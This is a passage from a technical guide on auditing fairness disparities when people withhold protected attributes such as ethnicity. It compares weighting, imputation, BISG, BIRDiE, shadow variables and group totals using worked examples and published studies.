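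Weighting also requires some people to disclose in every group defined by the recorded variables. If none of a branch's rejected applicants disclosed, no weight can represent them. If very few disclosed, their weights are large and the estimate becomes unstable. A common measure of the lost precision is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is a person's weight. For 99 people with a weight of 1 and one person with a weight of 100, it is about 4. Auditors often cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but brings back some of the bias.

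### Filling in the missing group

Imputation predicts the missing attribute instead of the chance of disclosure. The auditor fits a model to the people who disclosed, using the recorded data and the outcome to predict the probability of belonging to each group. The auditor then applies the model to the people who withheld, draws a group at random for each person according to the predicted probabilities, and calculates the disparity in the completed dataset.

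In Case 2, 57% of disclosers with an adverse decision belong to group B (320 of 560). Another 840 people had an adverse decision and withheld their group, so the draws assign about 480 of them to group B and 360 to group A. These match the true counts, and the estimated disparity is 10 points.

A single set of draws would treat guesses as facts, and the confidence interval would be too narrow. Multiple imputation repeats the process m times, varying the fitted model each time to reflect its own uncertainty, and averages the m disparities. The variance of that average is

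average variance within the completed files + (1 + 1/m) × variance between them

The second term measures how much the answer depends on the guesses.

Two imputation shortcuts seriously distort the estimated group rates. One is to assign each person their most likely group instead of drawing a group at random. In Case 2, this puts all 840 withholders with an adverse decision in group B and all 1,720 others in group A. The other shortcut is to omit the outcome from the imputation model. Imputed group is then unrelated to the outcome, so both imputed groups have an adverse rate of 32.8%, and combining them with the disclosers narrows the gap between the two groups' rates.

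| Disparity in points (truly 10.0) | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosers only | 10.0 | 5.8 | 2.0 |
| Random draws, outcome in the model | 10.6 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| Random draws, outcome left out | 6.8 | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Likeliest group, outcome in the model | 7.5 | 27.4 | −2.5 |

Leaving the outcome out of the imputation model gives a worse answer than dropping the withholders in all three cases. The aim is to reproduce how ethnicity and the lending decision are related among people who withheld, so the model should generally include the decision, even though the decision cannot affect ethnicity. Leaving it out means assuming that the two are unrelated once the other data are taken into account. The outcome can be left out safely only when that assumption is true, for instance if an algorithm made the decision from inputs that the imputation model also contains.

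The second row of the table matches the weighting results exactly because, with so few categories, both methods use the same counts of disclosers by group and outcome. With many recorded variables, the results can differ because weighting relies on a good model of disclosure, while the other method relies on a good model of group membership.

They also share a weakness, because they learn only from disclosers. In Case 3, 33% of disclosers with an adverse decision belong to group B, so the model assigns that share of the matching withholders to group B. The true share is 82%, because members of group B with an adverse decision were the most likely to withhold. No test on the disclosers would reveal this error, since the model could predict their groups well and still be wrong about withholders. The membership part of the multi-task pricing network also learns only from disclosers, so it has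 the same weakness.

Experiments that deliberately delete data give limited guidance on withheld characteristics. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* compared the fairness of four types of classification model after imputation with results on complete data. Only three comparisons showed a statistically significant link between the reason data were missing and the best imputation method. Two concerned sex in US census data (differences in outcome rates and in false-positive rates), and one concerned age in German credit data. Fairness and accuracy tended to fall together, with no general trade-off between them. But the researchers deleted other variables and kept sex and age complete, so their results describe how imputation affects a model's behaviour, not how well imputation recovers a withheld characteristic.

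### Inferring the group from surname and address

Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) predicts a person's race from their surname and where they live. It was developed for US health research. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in a 2013 case over racial disparities in car loans, and the case cost the lender, Ally, $98 million. According to *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026), insurance regulators in Colorado (in a draft testing framework) and New York (in guidance) have since considered inferring a customer's group when the insurer has no direct record of it.

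With S for surname and G for the area where a person lives, the formula is

P(A = a | S, G) = P(A = a | S) × P(G | A = a) ÷ the sum of the same product over all groups

The first term comes from a census table of surnames by race. The second is the share of the group's population that lives in the area. Suppose 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 70% to group A, and the applicant's area is home to 2% of group B's population and 0.5% of group A's. The products are 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006 for group B and 0.7 × 0.005 = 0.0035 for group A, so the applicant has a 0.006 / (0.006 + 0.0035) = 63% chance of belonging to group B. A common extension, BIFSG, adds first names.

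None of these inputs depends on whether the applicant answered the firm's question, which is the main reason to use the method in an audit with withheld answers. The auditor loses that advantage by using BISG only for customers who withheld. In Case 1, group B makes up 40% of all customers but 62.5% of those who withheld. Census tables can at best reproduce the 40%, so the auditor should apply BISG to everyone, including people whose group is on record.

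The formula relies on two assumptions. The first is that surname and location are unrelated within each group. This assumption fails when relatives who share a surname live near each other, as they often do. It can also fail when the groups are broad. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that an Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States and to have a higher income.

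The second assumption, that the census tables describe the firm's customers, can be badly wrong. In the Los Angeles area, Hispanic people are 45.1% of the population but were 17.4% of the 2023 home-purchase applicants in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*. Adjusting the population figures for applicants' incomes lowered the Hispanic share to 26%. The adjustment did not narrow the gap for Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, who were 31.4% of the sample but 15.9% of the adjusted figures.

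Standard BISG also handles rare surnames poorly, giving all those missing from the census list the same generic probabilities. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) tries to fill this gap by learning from patterns such as the spelling of listed names. Outside the United States, tables of surnames by race are often unavailable, so *ℓBISG* (2026) proposes using lists of names associated with each group instead. Surname and address also reveal very little about some protected characteristics, such as disability.

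### Likeliest group or probability weights

Once each person has a probability of belonging to each group, the auditor uses those probabilities to estimate the disparity between groups. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) analyses two common ways to do this. The thresholded estimator assigns people to a group if their probability exceeds a cut-off, such as 0.5 or 0.8, and drops anyone who doesn't exceed it for any group. The weighted estimator counts each person in every group in proportion to their probability of belonging to it. With two groups, A and B, someone with a 63% chance of belonging to B counts as 0.63 of a member of B and 0.37 of a member of A. These weights are probabilities of group membership, unlike the disclosure weights above.

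Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two neighbourhoods of 100 applicants each. Group A has 70 applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 30 in the poor one, and group B has the reverse. Neighbourhood is the only proxy, so a cut-off of 0.5 labels everyone in the rich neighbourhood as A and everyone in the poor one as B. The first two rows below use the lending policies from Chen and colleagues' example, and the last row and the weighted figures apply the same arithmetic. Each disparity is group A's approval rate minus group B's, which equals group B's refusal rate minus group A's.

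| Lending policy | True disparity | Thresholded | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the rich area and nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the rich area, 20% and 30% in the poor one | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
| Approves 80% of A and 70% of B in the rich area, 30% and 20% in the poor one | 30 | 54 | 21.6 |

Thresholding overstates the disparity in all three rows because it treats the difference between two neighbourhoods as if it were the difference between two groups. The weighted estimator is exactly right in the first row, where neighbours from different groups fare equally. Otherwise, as Chen and colleagues proved, its error in group a's rate in a large sample is

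−E[Cov(1{A = a}, Y | Z)] / P(A = a)

Z is the information in the proxy, and 1{A = a} equals 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else. The covariance measures whether members of group a have different outcomes from other people with the same Z. If group B does worse than its neighbours from group A, as in the last row, the weighted estimator attributes part of group B's disadvantage to group A and understates the disparity.

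Chen and colleagues then tested both estimators on about 17 million US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012. The public data contain no surnames, so the team used only the racial makeup of each applicant's census tract, much as the FCA relied on the ethnicity of local areas. Thresholding overstated the gaps in loan approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, and weighting understated them.

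The thresholded gaps were largest at high cut-offs. At a cut-off of 0.9, the method could not classify 63% of applicants, compared with 6.5% at 0.5. Those it still labelled as Black or Hispanic lived in areas where their group predominated, and group members in those areas had lower approval rates than those elsewhere. Lower cut-offs gave more accurate estimates in these data, but only because two errors happened to offset each other. The results did not carry over to Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, for whom thresholding could overstate or understate the gap and weighting was nearly right.

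The test used only applications with a recorded race, so it shows how proxies perform for people who disclosed their race. The errors could be different among people who withheld it.

Adding surnames does not guarantee a better result. *Principled Frequentist Estimation* cites a study of small-business loans by Greenwald and colleagues, in which the estimated gap in approval rates was 1.4 percentage points when weighted by BISG probabilities and 2.3 when the researchers inferred race from photographs. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG often labels members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. An auditor would then attribute some of a minority group's best outcomes to White customers.

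Overall accuracy does not reliably indicate the size of such errors. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) describes an experiment by Awasthi and colleagues in which several prediction models, all between 82% and 85% accurate, distorted measured fairness in different ways because they misclassified different people.

### Inferred groups in a pricing regression

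Insurance audits often regress premiums on ethnicity and other factors. Xin and colleagues showed that when the ethnicity labels are inferred, each group's coefficient becomes a mixture of the true group effects. Suppose group A pays £400 on average and group B pays £600. If 80% of the people labelled B and 5% of those labelled A really belong to group B, and the labelling errors are unrelated to price, the labelled groups pay £560 and £410. The measured gap is £150 instead of £200, and a larger sample would not correct the error.

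Labelling errors that are correlated with price can bias the estimated disparity in either direction. Xin and colleagues linked North Carolina voters, whose race is on record, to car insurance premiums for their ZIP codes. Errors in inferred race varied with an area's racial makeup and economic conditions, and remained correlated with premiums after controlling for other factors. Some estimated disparities were too small and others too large.

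### What BIRDiE assumes

Weighting by probability is correct if the outcome is unrelated to group among people with the same surname, address and other data in the proxy. An auditor who suspects discrimination can hardly assume that. McCartan and colleagues replace it with a different assumption in a method called BIRDiE (Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation):

Y ⊥ S | (A, G, X)

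Surname must be unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place with the same recorded characteristics, but race itself may affect the outcome in any way. Surname is then what economists call an instrument, because it carries information about race but has no other connection with the outcome.

The method works because a surname's average outcome is a mixture of the group rates:

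P(Y = 1 | S, G, X) = Σ P(Y = 1 | A, G, X) × P(A | S, G, X), summed over the groups

The firm's file gives the left-hand side and BISG gives the last term, which leaves one unknown rate per group. There are far more surnames than groups, so the auditor has more than enough equations to solve for these rates, provided the surnames differ in their racial makeup.

Suppose two surnames are equally common in an area. Group B accounts for 80% of people with the first surname and 20% of those with the second, and the lender refuses 18% and 12% of them. If a and b are the refusal rates of the two groups, then

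0.2a + 0.8b = 0.18 and 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.12

The only solution is a = 10% and b = 20%, a disparity of 10 points. Assigning everyone to their most likely group would give 6 points, and weighting by probability would give 3.6 points. Nobody had to disclose anything to the lender, so the answer would be the same in Cases 1, 2 and 3.

With real data, solving the equations directly can produce impossible results, such as negative rates. BIRDiE instead uses its current estimate of the group rates to update each person's race probabilities based on their outcome, then re-estimates the rates from the updated probabilities. It repeats these steps until the rates and probabilities stop changing. Weighting by the final probabilities gives the same disparity as BIRDiE. As with imputation, the probabilities have to take the outcome into account.

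### The test in North Carolina

McCartan and colleagues tested BIRDiE on a million registered voters in North Carolina, where almost everyone states their race when they register. The outcome was party registration, and Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to register as Democrats.

| Method | Estimated gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Stated race | 54.6 |
| Weighting by BISG probability | 24.1 |
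| Likeliest group | 32.5 |
| BIRDiE, separate rates for each area | 47.9 |
| BIRDiE, areas sharing information | 48.5 |

All four estimates used the same BISG probabilities, and the race with the highest probability was correct for 79.6% of voters. The choice of estimator therefore mattered far more than the quality of the predictions, although BIRDiE still understated the gap by about 6 points. Finer geographic data barely improved its overall accuracy.

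To check the surname assumption, the researchers also sorted surnames into nine groups by origin. Among people of the same race in the same place, party registration was still slightly related to surname group, with correlations mostly around 0.01. Allowing for surname group changed the estimated registration rates by 1 percentage point on average and 3.6 at most. This is reassuring about national origin, but the check could not detect differences between surnames in the same group.

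The researchers removed voters with no stated race and those they could not match to a commercial file, together 22.1% of records. BIRDiE recovered most of the gap among the remaining voters, but nobody knows the true gap among those removed, which limits what the test shows about withheld answers.

In a second application, McCartan and colleagues studied 17 million US tax returns, which do not record race. They estimated that 10.6% of White filers claimed the mortgage interest deduction, compared with 6.5% of Black, 4.6% of Hispanic and 12% of Asian filers. The method can therefore handle a very large file, but there are no true figures to check these estimates against.

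### Where the surname assumption fails

McCartan and colleagues acknowledge that discrimination based on names breaks the assumption. If an employer rejects applicants because their names sound foreign, surname affects the outcome directly. Weighting by probability could still work if the proxy included everything the employer saw or, for an algorithm, all its inputs. But for a price based on dozens of rating factors, the auditor would need the ethnic makeup of customers with each combination of factors, which census tables do not supply.

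Surname-based proxies can also fail for married women, because most in the United States take their husband's surname, which reflects his race. Dasanaike (2026), in *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation*, studied more than 38 million voters in six states that record race. With first names included, the proxy correctly identified 64.8% of Asian men but only 55.2% of Asian women. Among Hispanic women in North Carolina who had changed their surname and lived with a man of another race who shared the new one, accuracy was 10.9% with the current surname and 50.6% with the earlier one.

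These errors matter more because the women affected differ from others of their race. In the three states that record party, 35.4% of Asian women with a White partner registered as Democrats, compared with 51.9% of those with an Asian partner (counting only the two main parties). BIRDiE estimated a 9.4-point difference in Democratic registration between Asian women and men, but the actual difference was 5.2 points.

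A change to the two-surname example shows how this happens. Suppose group B's overall refusal rate is still 20%, but the lender refuses 22% of group B members with the first surname and 12% of those with the second, most of whom acquired it by marriage. Group A's rate is still 10% for both surnames. The lender now refuses 19.6% of all people with the first surname and 10.4% of all people with the second, and solving the equations gives a disparity of 15.3 points instead of the true 10.

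For estimates that weight by probability, Dasanaike derived the size of the error in the average outcome of women of one race:

m(1 − m)(p₀ − p₁) / [m × p₁ + (1 − m) × p₀] × δ

Here m is the share of those women who have the surname of a husband of another race. The proxy gives these women an average probability p₁ of belonging to their own race, and gives other women of that race p₀. The last term, δ, is the average outcome of the other women minus that of the women with such a surname. The error is largest where the group is small and its members often marry outside it. For Asian women's Democratic registration, the formula predicts an error of 0.7 points in New York and 3.0 to 4.1 points in states such as Montana and Maine. For BIRDiE, it understates the error in the gender gap, predicting 1.4 points when the actual error was 4.2.

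Dasanaike tried several corrections. Using maiden names found in the middle-name field cut the 4.2-point error to 2.8. Also ignoring the surnames of women who had no maiden name available and shared a surname with a partner cut it to 1.2. That second correction made the estimated gender gap in turnout less accurate among Black voters, because their surnames carry useful information about race. An auditor comparing women and men within an ethnic group should therefore run the analysis with and without married surnames and report both results.

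Location can cause a similar problem in simpler versions of the method. *Principled Frequentist Estimation* replaces BIRDiE's model with an ordinary regression of the outcome on the race probabilities, which requires both surname and location to be unrelated to the outcome within each race. Pricing by postcode violates this condition. In the paper's simulations, a direct effect of location on approval biased the regression, and an effect of about 30 percentage points made the regression less accurate than weighting or thresholding. Leaving location out of the proxy avoids the problem but makes the estimates more variable. BIRDiE can instead estimate separate rates for each area.

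In the same paper's test on 54,248 Los Angeles mortgage applications, the typical error in the ratio of Black to White approval rates was 10.6 percentage points with standard weighting and 2.2 with regression using income-adjusted population figures. But the public data have no surnames, so the researchers generated them at random for each race. This made the surname assumption true by construction, so the test cannot show whether it holds for real applicants.

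When an auditor doubts both assumptions, the weighting and regression estimates can sometimes bracket the true disparity. Elzayn, Black and colleagues showed in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* that weighting gives a lower limit and regression an upper one under two conditions. Among people to whom the proxy assigns the same probability of belonging to group B, those in B must have higher outcome rates than those in group A. Within each group, outcome rates must also rise with that probability. Both conditions hold in the example with married surnames, where weighting gives 5.5 points, regression gives 15.3, and the true disparity is 10.

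Elzayn and colleagues check the conditions on a small set of people whose group is known, and assume these people come from the same population as everyone else. If they are people who chose to tell the firm their group, selective withholding can undermine the check. Without any such condition, a proxy can generally only narrow the disparity to a range, as Kallus and colleagues showed in 2022.

### Assumptions compared

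Every method below uses data on people who withheld, but each fills the gap with a different assumption.

| Method | Main assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-probability weighting | People with the same records and outcome disclose at the same rate in every group | Withholding that depends on the group, an outcome left out of the model, or kinds of people who almost never disclose |
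| Multiple imputation | Disclosers and withholders with the same records and outcome have the same group makeup | Withholding that depends on the group, an outcome left out of the model, or using the likeliest group instead of random draws |
| Likeliest group from BISG | People labelled as a group have the same average outcome as its true members | Outcomes that vary between neighbourhoods, or mislabelled people with unusual outcomes |
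| Weighting by BISG probability | Group is unrelated to the outcome among people with the same surname, address and other proxy data, and census tables match the firm's customers | Neighbours from different groups who fare differently, or customers unlike the local population |
| BIRDiE | Surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same group, place and recorded characteristics, and the BISG probabilities are right | Discrimination by name, differences within broad ethnic categories, married surnames, or customers unlike the local population |

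## Correcting when disclosure depends on the attribute itself

Weighting barely helps in Case 3, because the two groups disclose at different rates even among people with the same outcome. To correct for this, an auditor needs a stronger assumption about who withholds, another recorded variable, reliable group totals or a model of disclosure.

### When only the group matters

If disclosure depends only on the group, as in Case 1, the auditor only has to correct the group sizes. *Estimating average causal effects with incomplete exposure and confounders* uses a looser version of this condition, which lets disclosure also depend on other background data. The paper allows unrecorded factors to influence both a person's exposure (here, their group) and whether the file records it. Methods that assume MAR are biased in this situation. Bartlett and colleagues found that in a linear regression,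 the bias may be moderately large for the intercept but is sometimes modest for the effects of the explanatory variables.

An auditor can work out the group sizes from the outcomes of the people who withheld. Let a be the number of people in group A who withhold for each one who discloses, and let b be the same figure for group B. These are the odds of withholding, and the groups' disclosure rates are 1/(1 + a) and 1/(1 + b). If only the group matters, each group has the same odds whatever the decision, so for each outcome

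number who withheld = a × (number in group A who disclosed) + b × (number in group B who disclosed)

The calculations that follow use the invented cases, not a published study. In Case 1, 520 people with an adverse decision withheld their group, as did 2,680 others:

480a + 400b = 520

4,320a + 1,600b = 2,680

The only solution is a = 0.25 and b = 1, which means disclosure rates of 80% in group A and 50% in group B. Group A therefore has 4,800 × 1.25 = 6,000 members and group B has 2,000 × 2 = 4,000. An insurer can now use the correct weights, which raises the discrimination-free price from £129 to the true £140 without any outside figure.

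Goel and colleagues state that if a variable's value affects whether people disclose it, the incomplete data cannot in general show how common each value is. The equations avoid this problem by using a second variable, the outcome, whose rate differs between the groups.

The same method exposes the wrong assumption in Case 3. The equations there are

480a + 240b = 680

4,320a + 1,760b = 2,520

and the solution is a = −3.1 and b = 9. A group cannot have a negative number of withholders, so disclosure must depend on something besides the group. Case 2 also gives a negative value, a = −2.1. With two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, this is the earlier check in another form, because neither value is negative only if the withholders' adverse rate lies between the two groups' rates among disclosers.

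### When the equations give no answer or a wrong one

If both groups have the same adverse rate, the two equations are equivalent and have infinitely many solutions. If the rates are nearly equal, there is one solution, but small chance differences can change it greatly. Suppose the rates are 10% and 11%, with the same numbers of disclosers and the same disclosure rates as in Case 1. The file would then show 340 adverse decisions among the 3,200 withholders. A chance increase to 350, which would be ordinary in a group of that size, would change the estimated disclosure rates from 80% and 50% to 96% and 40%.

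With three ethnic groups, a yes-or-no outcome gives only two equations for three unknowns. The auditor can get more equations by splitting the counts further, for example by claim size, provided that claim size does not affect disclosure within a group. If there are then more equations than unknowns, any disagreement between the equations is evidence against the assumption.

A false assumption can also produce a plausible answer. Suppose group A discloses at 80% as before, but in group B 60% of people with an adverse decision disclose and 50% of the others do. The disclosed subset then gives a disparity of 13.1 points instead of 10. The equations give a = 0.45 and b = 0.47, so the two groups appear to disclose at almost the same rate, 69% and 68%. An auditor could detect the error only with an outside figure for group B's share, which is 40% rather than the 31% the solution implies.

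### Shadow variables

In these equations the outcome acts as what statisticians call a shadow variable: a recorded variable that is related to the missing one but has no separate connection with whether it is missing. Miao, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Geng (2015), in *Identification and Doubly Robust Estimation of Data Missing Not at Random*, set out the conditions for a missing outcome. For a missing attribute, a shadow variable Z has to meet two conditions:

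- Z ⊥ R | (A, X, Y). Among people with the same group, records and outcome, Z does not affect who discloses.
- Z is related to A among people with the same X and Y.

If the attribute and the shadow variable each have two values, these conditions are enough to identify all the unknowns, as long as some people in each group disclose. Miao and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Ma, Geng and Hu, and explain it by counting the unknowns and the data available to estimate them. For people with the same X and Y, there are five unknowns: three for how people divide among the four combinations of group and Z, and two for the groups' disclosure rates. The file contains four counts of disclosers (by group and Z) and two counts of withholders (by Z). As shares of the total, these six counts give five independent values, because the shares must add up to 1.

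Unlike the first method, this one allows disclosure to depend on both the group and the outcome, so it can handle Case 3. Suppose there are two types of surname, and 20% of group A and 80% of group B have a type 1 surname, whatever the decision.

| Decision | Surname | Group A, disclosed | Group B, disclosed | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | Type 1 | 96 | 192 | 472 |
| Adverse | Type 2 | 384 | 48 | 208 |
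| Other | Type 1 | 864 | 1,408 | 1,368 |
| Other | Type 2 | 3,456 | 352 | 1,152 |

The auditor now solves a separate pair of equations for each decision. For adverse decisions they are 96a + 192b = 472 and 384a + 48b = 208, which give a = 0.25 and b = 2.33. These correspond to disclosure rates of 80% in group A and 30% in group B. The other two rows give 80% and 55%. These are the true rates, and applying them to the disclosers gives 600 adverse decisions in group A and 800 in group B, a disparity of 10 points.

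A shadow variable must have at least as many values as the missing variable, according to *Semiparametric Difference-in-Differences Estimation With Missing Not at Random Data* (2026), unless the analyst assumes a specific formula for how the odds of being missing depend on the missing value. For example, Miao and colleagues point out that a two-valued shadow variable cannot in general identify a three-valued missing variable. The values must also distinguish the groups, so five surname types would not separate five ethnic groups if two of those groups had the same mix of surnames.

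### Judging a candidate

Examples from medicine and the social sciences show what makes a plausible shadow variable. Miao and colleagues describe a study of children's mental health in which some teachers did not return an assessment, but every child had a parent's report. The parent's report is closely related to the teacher's view and probably has no further influence on whether the teacher responds. *Nonparametric Estimation of Path-specific Effects in Presence of Nonignorable Missing Covariates* (2024) uses alcoholic hepatitis as a shadow variable for drinking, which some patients did not report. More generally, *Efficient Nonparametric Inference for Mediation Analysis with Nonignorable Missing Confounders* (2024) suggests looking for a fully recorded proxy of the missing variable, or a version of it measured with error.

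Proxies for protected attributes are easy to find. The harder question is whether they affect disclosure in some other way.

| Candidate | Missing attribute | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | Ethnicity | Staff fill in blanks from surnames, software matches files by name, or trust in the firm varies by national origin within a broad category |
| First name | Sex | People whose name suggests the wrong sex withhold for that reason |
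| Postcode | Ethnicity | Branches differ in how they ask, or neighbourhoods differ in how far they trust the firm |
| Request for large-print letters | Disability | People who have already told the firm about a need have less reason to withhold |
| Outcome of the decision | Any | The firm asks after the decision, or an unrecorded trait affects both the decision and disclosure |

Surname is probably the best of these for ethnicity when customers fill in the form themselves. It is less suitable for US mortgage applications made in person, where staff may use the surname to record an ethnicity that the applicant declined to give.

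BIRDiE, described earlier, also relies on surnames, but it assumes that surname is unrelated to the *outcome* within each ethnic group, whereas a shadow variable must be unrelated to *disclosure*. If a lender discriminates by name, BIRDiE's assumption fails, but surname can still be a valid shadow variable, provided no unrecorded factor affects both the decision and disclosure. The shadow method also estimates how surnames relate to ethnicity from the firm's own customers who disclose, so the firm's customers need not resemble the population in a census table. But it requires enough people in each group to disclose, which BIRDiE does not.

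The correction can still reduce the bias when the surname condition fails modestly. Suppose that in group B, 32.5% of people with a type 1 surname disclose after an adverse decision and 57.5% after other decisions, compared with 20% and 45% of those with a type 2 surname. The group's overall disclosure rates are the same as in Case 3. The equations then give a disparity of 8.4 points, which is below the true 10 but much closer to it than the 2.0 points among disclosers. They also put group B at 3,737 people instead of 4,000, so an auditor with a reliable outside total could tell that something was wrong.

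The auditor cannot tell whether surname itself influences disclosure by testing whether it predicts disclosure. If group B withholds more often, surnames common in group B will be associated with withholding even if surname itself has no effect on disclosure. Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, found the same pattern in simulations where the shadow variable was valid by construction. The better it predicted the missing value, the more strongly it appeared related to whether the value was missing.

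### What a weak shadow variable costs

A shadow variable can satisfy both conditions and still be nearly useless if it is only weakly related to the missing variable. Bücker varied the strength of this relationship in simulations of a missing outcome. With a correlation of 0.05 and 500 people, the typical error of one shadow-variable estimator was 0.73, worse than the 0.50 from dropping incomplete cases. With a correlation of 0.5 and 8,000 people, the estimator's error was 0.025.

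Standard confidence intervals can hide the problem. At a correlation of 0.05, standard 95% intervals for how strongly missingness depended on the missing value contained the true value in 90% to 92% of simulations. Intervals designed for weak shadow variables contained it about 95% of the time, but they were usually infinitely wide, with finite endpoints in no more than 7% of runs.

Bücker also re-examined a 2013 credit study that Bücker had co-written. A German bank had accepted 4,000 of 9,780 loan applicants and knew repayment outcomes only for those 4,000. The 2013 study used months at the current address as the shadow variable because it seemed unrelated to acceptance. But it was also almost unrelated to repayment, scoring 0.33 on a relevance test where 10 is the usual minimum. None of the 13 recorded characteristics passed both tests. The four that passed the test for being unrelated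 to acceptance scored at most 3.0 for relevance. Only the credit bureau score passed the relevance test, at 16.8, but it was one of the strongest predictors of acceptance.

Bücker argues that this was bound to happen, because a bank that selects applicants by predicted repayment will use any characteristic that predicts repayment well. The argument does not apply directly to withheld ethnicity, because the customer decides whether to answer and has no reason to consult a list of characteristics that predict ethnicity. An auditor can still follow Bücker's advice to check relevance first by measuring how well surname predicts ethnicity among disclosers. The auditor should also report the largest weight and the effective sample size after correction.

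A shadow variable may narrow the range of possible answers even when it cannot identify a single one. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) had language models rate customers' satisfaction from transcripts of service conversations, and used these ratings as shadow variables for the customers' own missing ratings. In partly simulated tests, this narrowed the range of possible values for average satisfaction by about 89%.

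### Known group totals and one restriction

An auditor may have a reliable figure for the size of each group, for example from an earlier survey that every customer answered anonymously. In Case 3, totals of 6,000 and 4,000 would show that 1,200 members of group A and 2,000 members of group B withheld. The file also shows that 680 of these 3,200 people had an adverse decision, but not how many were in each group, so the totals alone give only a range for the disparity.

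One more restriction narrows the range to a single figure. Suppose the auditor has good reason to think that members of group A who withhold have the same 10% adverse rate as those who disclose. Then 120 of the 1,200 had an adverse decision, and the other 560 adverse decisions must belong to group B. Group B's rate is (240 + 560) / 4,000 = 20%, and the disparity is 10 points.

The answer depends heavily on which restriction the auditor chooses. The next table applies three to each case, using the correct totals throughout.

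| Disparity in points (truly 10.0) | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withholders in group A have the same adverse rate as its disclosers | 10.0 | 21.8 | 10.0 |
| Withholders in group B have the same adverse rate as its disclosers | 10.0 | −4.8 | −3.3 |
| An adverse decision changes the odds of disclosing by the same factor in both groups | 10.0 | 10.0 | 5.4 |

In Case 3, applying the first restriction to the wrong group reverses the sign of the disparity, making group A appear to do worse. The third restriction also fails in Case 3, although it looks the most even-handed, because an adverse decision discourages disclosure only in group B. All nine results fit the recorded data and the totals exactly, so choosing between the restrictions requires evidence about why people withhold. If interviews showed that members of group B feared the consequences of answering after being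 refused, and that members of group A skipped the question out of indifference, the first restriction would be the natural choice.

Errors in the totals also matter, but less. If the auditor believed that group B made up 35% of customers instead of 40%, the first restriction would give 11.4 points in Case 3.

### A joint model of COVID-19 and missing race

Group totals for many small areas or age groups can replace a restriction like those above. Trangucci, Chen and Zelner (2022), in *Modeling Racial/Ethnic Differences in COVID-19 Incidence*, used this approach to study the first wave of the pandemic in Wayne County, Michigan, which includes Detroit. Their data covered 19,288 confirmed cases from March to June 2020, and race was missing for 3,464 of them (18%). Census figures gave the population of each racial group by age and sex in 13 areas.

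Their model describes infection and recording together. In its simplest form, group j has an infection rate λⱼ and a recording rate pⱼ, and Eᵢⱼ is the number of its members in population stratum i, such as women in their thirties. The expected counts are

cases recorded as group j in stratum i = pⱼ × λⱼ × Eᵢⱼ

cases without race in stratum i = Σ (1 − pⱼ) × λⱼ × Eᵢⱼ, summed over the groups

Strata with different racial makeup then show which groups the unrecorded cases come from. Suppose one stratum has 8,000 people in group A and 2,000 in group B, with 20 unrecorded cases, and another has 3,000 and 7,000, with 45 unrecorded cases. If each group has the same rate of unrecorded cases in both strata, those rates must be 1 per 1,000 people in group A and 6 per 1,000 in group B. If the rates of recorded cases are 9 and 14 per 1,000, the full infection rates are 10 and 20, and the recording rates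 are 90% and 70%. Group B's risk is twice group A's, whereas the recorded cases alone give a ratio of 1.56.

The method works only if the groups' populations vary across strata in different ways. If every stratum had the same racial makeup, the equations would all contain the same information. Trangucci and colleagues proved that the simple model has a unique solution under this condition. Their full model lets infection and the recording of race vary by age, sex and area. It assumes that within an area, age and sex have the same proportional effect on infection in every racial group, and the same effect on the odds that race is recorded.

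The table gives their estimates, with 80% credible intervals for the recording rates (ranges that contain the true rate with 80% probability, if the model is right). The last three columns show infection risk relative to White residents.

| Group | Cases with race recorded | Joint model | Cases without race dropped | Multiple imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 94% (89–98%) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
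| Asian or Pacific Islander | 90% (81–97%) | 1.08 | 1.01 | 1.18 |
| Hispanic | 87% (78–95%) | 1.69 | 1.50 | 1.66 |
| Black | 85% (81–91%) | 3.01 | 2.63 | 2.79 |
| Other | 58% (45–77%) | 6.55 | 3.78 | 4.10 |

If the joint model is right, dropping cases without race understated the relative risk for Black residents by about an eighth. The evidence that recording depended on race is strongest for the "other" group, but that group's data are also the most doubtful. The 2010 census had no Middle Eastern category, and the county has a large Middle Eastern population, so the census and the health department may have classified the same people differently. Some Hispanic patients may also have been counted as "other" because their ethnicity was missing. Either problem could inflate the group's estimated risk.

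The joint model and the complete-case model, which dropped incomplete cases, fitted the recorded cases equally well, so their fit to those cases cannot show which is right. In simulations, the joint model's 50% intervals for the relative risk of Black and White residents contained the true value about half the time, as they should, while the complete-case model's almost never did. But the researchers simulated the data from the joint model, so this result shows only that the method works when its assumptions hold. Even then, it performed poorly for small groups when race was recorded for few cases. With race recorded for 20% of cases, the 50% interval for the "other" group contained the true value only 12% of the time.

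Small groups also make the results sensitive to the prior, the distribution a Bayesian analyst assumes for the unknown rates before seeing the data. Trangucci and colleagues showed that when a group is much smaller than the majority, this sensitivity can persist no matter how large the population gets, unless the number of strata also grows.

A firm would find the census totals harder to use because its customers may differ from the local population. In Wayne County, the resident population was the right base for calculating risk because any resident could catch COVID-19.

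### Selection models

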